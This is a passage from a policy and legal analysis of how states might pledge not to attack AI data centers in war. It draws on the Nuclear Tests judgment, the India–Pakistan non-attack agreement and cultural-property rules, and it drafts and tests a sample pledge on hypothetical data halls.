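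UNIDIR suggests that states discuss shared infrastructure in the Global Mechanism, the UN's new forum on digital security. The ICRC's *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) discusses how to protect civilian data and how to address the risks when armed forces use civilian systems, but it is not meant to give definitive answers.

Some writers on AI strategy want data centers to stay vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a ban on putting them in bunkers or submarines, to make states more confident that nobody is building dangerous AI out of reach. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections of their rivals. They also want states to spare sites that only serve consumers. If states did so, that would amount to a limited non-attack pledge in return for openness.

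A broad agreement looks unlikely at present. Officials from 85 countries met in Spain in February 2026 to discuss military AI, but the United States and China declined to sign a non-binding declaration there (Capacity, *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*, 2026). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to exchange technical best practices and avoid anything like an arms control deal. A state that wanted a pledge soon might therefore have to start alone.

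### When a promise binds the state that makes it

A state can bind itself legally without signing a treaty. The leading case began in 1973, when Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The following year, the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would stop these tests after completing the 1974 series.

In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. Such declarations "may have the effect of creating legal obligations" if the state intends to be bound. France's promise was binding even though France had received nothing in return, and no other state had to accept it. Because France now had a duty to stop the tests, the Court found that there was no dispute left to decide.

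The judgment also shows why the wording of a pledge matters. When France resumed nuclear testing in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The Court refused, because the new tests were underground and its 1974 judgment concerned tests in the atmosphere. Similarly, a state that had promised not to bomb AI data centers could argue that it remained free to wreck their cooling systems with malicious software.

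Under the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), a declaration can bind a state only if it is public, shows a will to be bound, and comes from somebody with authority to bind the state, such as its president or foreign minister. It can be oral or written. Its terms must be clear and specific, and if the extent of the obligation is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. It can't create duties for other states unless they clearly accept them.

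A state can't revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. Whether it may withdraw depends on any terms it set for withdrawal, how far others have relied on the promise and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. If a host state had cancelled plans for air defenses because of a neighbor's pledge, it would have a good argument that the neighbor could not suddenly withdraw the pledge. But war may well count as a fundamental change, so a state making a pledge meant for wartime should specify that it remains in force during war.

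Courts don't treat every public promise as binding. In a 1986 border case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the International Court of Justice ruled that a remark by Mali's president was not a legal commitment, noting that the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted to bind themselves. Two rivals negotiating over each other's data centers could also make an agreement, so a vague statement at a press conference would probably not bind either of them.

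Many pledges are political and not legally binding. In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, air or sea. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test five months earlier, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The American commitment was public and specific, but the US government presented it as a norm of responsible behavior, not a legal obligation.

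More than 30 other states joined the United States in pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to do the same. No state is known to have carried out such a test in the three years after the American announcement. That is encouraging, though such tests were already rare. Most supporters also gave up little, because they had no such missiles. The pledge covers only testing, not wartime use, whereas a pledge on data centers would matter most during a war.

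A political pledge is easier to make, and a government could announce one within weeks, but breaking a binding pledge has legal consequences. Under the 1923 cable ruling that Abuwasel cites, a state owes no compensation for a legitimate act of war. But if a state had bound itself not to strike a site, striking it would be unlawful even if the site was a military objective, and the state that received the promise could demand reparation. That state might still have no court to hear its claim, since the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction.

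### Existing protective arrangements

States have tried several ways of giving places or systems extra protection. These methods differ in who chooses what to protect and whether military use ends the protection.

| Arrangement | Who chooses what it covers | Does military use end protection? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan agreement, 1988 | Each country lists its own nuclear sites | No | No nuclear site harmed in the 2025 fighting |
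| Enhanced protection of cultural property, 1999 | A committee of 12 states, at a state's request | Yes, if the site becomes a military objective and strict conditions are met | Limited, because Russia, Israel and the United States have not joined |
| Demilitarized zones, 1977 | The warring parties, by agreement | Yes, if it is a serious breach of the agreement | Rarely used |
| UN norm on critical infrastructure, 2015 | Each state, without a common list | Yes, where the law permits an attack | States have repeatedly ignored it |
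| Digital emblem | Authorities that control use of the red cross and similar emblems | Yes, under the existing rules for hospitals and aid work | Still in development |

The closest precedent is the agreement that India and Pakistan signed in December 1988, which came into force in 1991. It bars each country from "undertaking, encouraging, or participating in" actions aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. The agreement protects far more than Article 56 of Additional Protocol I does, because it covers research reactors and enrichment plants as well as power stations and has no exception for military use.

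Every January, the two countries exchange the coordinates of their nuclear sites. According to the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024), they have done this for more than three decades, even during crises and when official channels were closed. The Stanley Center describes the lists as covering "at least a set" of each country's facilities, so they may be incomplete, and the agreement provides no inspections to check. Dalton's *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement* (2017) calls for an update.

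In the spring of 2025, India and Pakistan attacked each other's military sites with drones and aircraft, but no nuclear facility was harmed. NTI's *Risky Business* attributes much of this restraint to the two countries' agreement not to attack nuclear facilities, and NDTV's *Explained* also credits the agreement. It probably helped, but each country also had other strong reasons for restraint. Both have nuclear weapons, and radioactive material from a damaged reactor could drift back across the border.

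Enhanced protection for cultural property has more demanding rules. Under a 1999 protocol to the Hague Convention on cultural property, a state can ask a committee to list a site of the greatest importance for humanity. The state must declare that it won't use the site for military purposes or to shield military sites. If it breaks that promise and the site becomes a military objective, an enemy may attack the site only if there is no other feasible way to end the military use. Unless immediate self-defense makes these steps impossible, the enemy must also give a warning, allow reasonable time to comply and make the decision at the highest operational level. Both attacking a listed site and using one to support military action can be crimes.

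These rules are a good model for shared data centers because they put duties on both sides, but their weakness is that some states have not joined the protocol. In September 2023 the committee gave provisional enhanced protection to 20 Ukrainian sites, including Saint Sophia Cathedral in Kyiv. Russia is not a party to the protocol, and a Russian attack damaged the cathedral in June 2025.

Demilitarized zones depend on a direct agreement between the warring parties. Under Article 60 of Additional Protocol I, the parties must normally remove all combatants and mobile weapons from the zone and stop all activity there linked to the military effort. Running an army's logistics would be enough to make a data center fail the last condition. Enemies also have to trust each other enough to agree. In 2022 the UN secretary-general proposed a demilitarized perimeter around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant,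 but Russia, which held the plant, rejected it.

The UN norm covers only cyber operations, so it would not have applied to the missile and drone strikes of 2026. O'Grady and her co-authors explain that it is non-binding and asks states not to damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. The norm refers to cyber operations that violate international law, so it doesn't protect a data center that is a lawful target. In December 2015, months after UN experts agreed on the norm, a cyberattack that the United States later attributed to Russian military intelligence cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers.

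The digital emblem would be an electronic equivalent of the red cross, marking the systems of hospitals and humanitarian organizations with a signal that software can read and check. An internet standards body set up a working group on it in July 2025, and the developers announced a prototype in July 2026. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* points out that hospitals also rely on cloud services and data centers, which attackers can find hard to distinguish from the systems around them. The emblem might therefore help a cyber unit avoid a hospital's records in a shared cloud. It would not create new protection, and it wouldn't prevent a missile strike on the rest of the building.

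### A sample pledge

A pledge on AI data centers could combine the exchanged lists of the India–Pakistan agreement with the conditions for cultural property. Here is a short version:

1. This pledge covers halls that the host state has placed on a public list, at sites with at least 100 megawatts of AI computing. The list gives the coordinates of each hall and of its power, cooling and network equipment.
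2. The declaring state will not attack or sabotage a listed hall, or equipment that serves only listed halls, by physical or cyber means, in peace or war. It will not pay or help others to do so.
3. It will not delete, alter or lock model weights or other data in a listed hall. This clause does not cover copying.
4. A hall loses protection if armed forces or intelligence services use it to find targets, direct operations, analyze military intelligence or develop weapons, including cyberweapons. Military office work and logistics do not end protection if they take up less than 5% of the hall's computing.
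5. Before attacking a hall on this ground, the declaring state will notify the host state and give it 24 hours to end the use. It owes each host state only one such notice in any armed conflict.
6. The host state must let independent inspectors check how each listed hall is used. If it refuses, the hall comes off the list.
7. The loss of protection under this pledge does not in itself make an attack lawful.
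8. The declaring state intends to be legally bound toward every state that makes the same pledge. It may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but not during an armed conflict with the host state.

Clause 1 sets its threshold in terms of electrical power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* limits the number of calculations in a training run and tracks chips to enforce the limit. That makes sense for a treaty about what developers may train, but a non-attack pledge needs a measure that stays the same from one training run to the next. Outsiders can also estimate a site's power supply fairly easily.

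Clause 3 leaves out copying because states routinely spy on each other and would be unlikely to stop. A state could still copy a developer's most valuable file without breaking its pledge.

Under the allowance for logistics in clause 4, a state gives up a right to attack that it might otherwise have. The allowance also reflects how governments store data. Abuwasel notes that many require sensitive public data to stay in the country and extend this rule to defense contractors and accounting firms, so their files end up in the same local data centers as ordinary business data. If storing any military file ended a hall's protection, a host state might have few large commercial halls to list.

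### Testing the pledge on three sites

Hall A on the invented campus uses 150 megawatts to train a commercial model and does no military work, so an enemy already has no right to bomb it. The pledge would add protection against sabotage in peacetime and against secret changes that ruin the training run. It would also protect the hall if the army agreed to adopt the finished model for general use, even though an enemy could then argue under existing law that the hall was making something for the army. If the company began training the model to recognize targets for the army, the hall would lose its protection under clause 4.

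Hall B is a mixed case, using 95 megawatts for the public and 5 for the army's target recognition. Clause 4 removes its protection because of the kind of work, however small the share. The enemy must then give 24 hours' notice, but the army needs only six hours to move the work to the second campus. The army could prepare the move while the system in Hall B kept running, so the work might not be interrupted at all.

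A surprise missile strike on Hall B on the first night of an offensive would have deprived the army of 120 targets. By keeping the pledge, the enemy would give up that advantage but avoid seven expected civilian deaths and the loss of $1.9 billion of civilian servers. Many enemy commanders would consider this a bad bargain, because the 120 targets are their own guns, vehicles and positions, which the army can find and shell as long as its system keeps running.

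The limit of one notice per conflict prevents the army from keeping protection indefinitely by moving its targeting system from one listed hall to another every 23 hours. If the same work turned up in a listed hall on the second campus, the enemy could act at once, subject to the ordinary rules.

Hall C serves only the armed forces, so the host state could not list it. Clause 2 does not cover the shared substation either, so an attack on the substation could still cut power to Hall A unless Hall C had its own power supply.

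Listing halls separately also helps with the dispute over shared buildings. Even states that regard a whole shared building as a military objective could agree in advance to treat two halls under one roof as separate sites. That would fit the approach Alcala and Nasu take in Articles of War, where they assess a data center's buildings, servers and data separately.

Suppose the UAE and an enemy of the United States have both made the pledge, and the UAE has listed the halls of Stargate UAE. American ownership does not affect the halls' protection. If American forces use 50 megawatts in one hall to choose targets, the enemy must notify the UAE, because the UAE can order the operator to stop. If the UAE gives that order within 24 hours, the hall stays protected.

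If the UAE refuses, the hall loses the protection of the pledge, but clause 7 preserves the UAE's protection under the UN Charter, so the enemy would still need a right to use force there. Clause 6 could be hard to meet for data embassies. A host that has promised not to enter one can't send inspectors in without the other state's consent, and without that consent it could not keep the hall on the list.

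### Would a civilian-only pledge change anything?

A pledge limited to civilian sites might add little, because a state willing to bomb a civilian data center could also break a promise not to. Iran attacked Amazon's sites before establishing what they were used for, even though existing law already required it to find out first. A civilian-only pledge would also not cover many of the sites states most want to attack. CEOBS cites a Microsoft report that Ukrainian government data centers were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022, and a government's own data center is more likely than a retailer's to do some military work.

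Lists and notices would still make violations easier to recognize. Russia justified its strikes by describing Ukraine's data centers as a group. Under the sample pledge, it would have had to tell Ukraine which listed hall was doing military work and wait for a response. If it had bombed the hall without notice, other governments could have identified the breach without seeing secret intelligence. The risk of being identified would not stop a determined attacker, but it might matter to one that cared about its allies' support.

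A pledge covering military sites would offer more protection, but it would give armies a reason to move their computing into protected halls. The India–Pakistan agreement partly avoids this problem because a reactor does little for troops in a battle, whereas armies can use a data hall to find targets every minute. States are therefore unlikely to accept a similar ban for data centers with no exception for military use, and they would be right to refuse. The sample pledge makes a smaller concession by allowing some logistics, but even 5% of a 150-megawatt hall could run about 5,000 chips.

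The pledge would also remove the threat that Hendrycks and his co-authors want to use against dangerous AI projects. A state that feared a rival's progress might sign only if the rival accepted limits on its own conduct. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to trample other countries. One of its ideas is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications that AI models are trained to follow, but it concedes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behavior. Rivals would take a risk by giving up sabotage in return for that promise alone.

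### Can anyone check for military use?

Secrecy is probably the most serious practical obstacle. Armies won't disclose which data halls they use, and Buzatu points out that cloud systems are opaque to outsiders for good security and commercial reasons. Letting an inspector read every customer's files would effectively allow spying.

Inspectors could learn something about a site's AI work without reading its files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes separating AI computing from other computing, so that inspectors can learn more about the AI work from measurements such as a site's power use. It rates this separation as highly feasible within one to two years. It also suggests keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, where inspections could expose secrets.

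But inspectors can't tell from power use whether a model is examining drone images for an army or holiday photographs for the public. To check that, they would need customer records, network connections and some way of sampling the work. O'Grady and her co-authors suggest that companies label military workloads, which could make an audit easier. They also warn that many companies can't yet separate military work from civilian services, particularly when a government buys the same commercial product as everyone else. A host government could also cheat by renting computing through a front company and labeling the work as weather forecasting.

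The public list poses a limited security risk, because large data centers are difficult to hide, as UNIDIR notes, and an enemy will usually know where they are. Omissions from the list would reveal more, since an unlisted hall on a listed campus would attract suspicion. To avoid drawing attention to Hall C, a government might also leave several civilian halls off the list, and those halls would then have only the protection the law already gives them.
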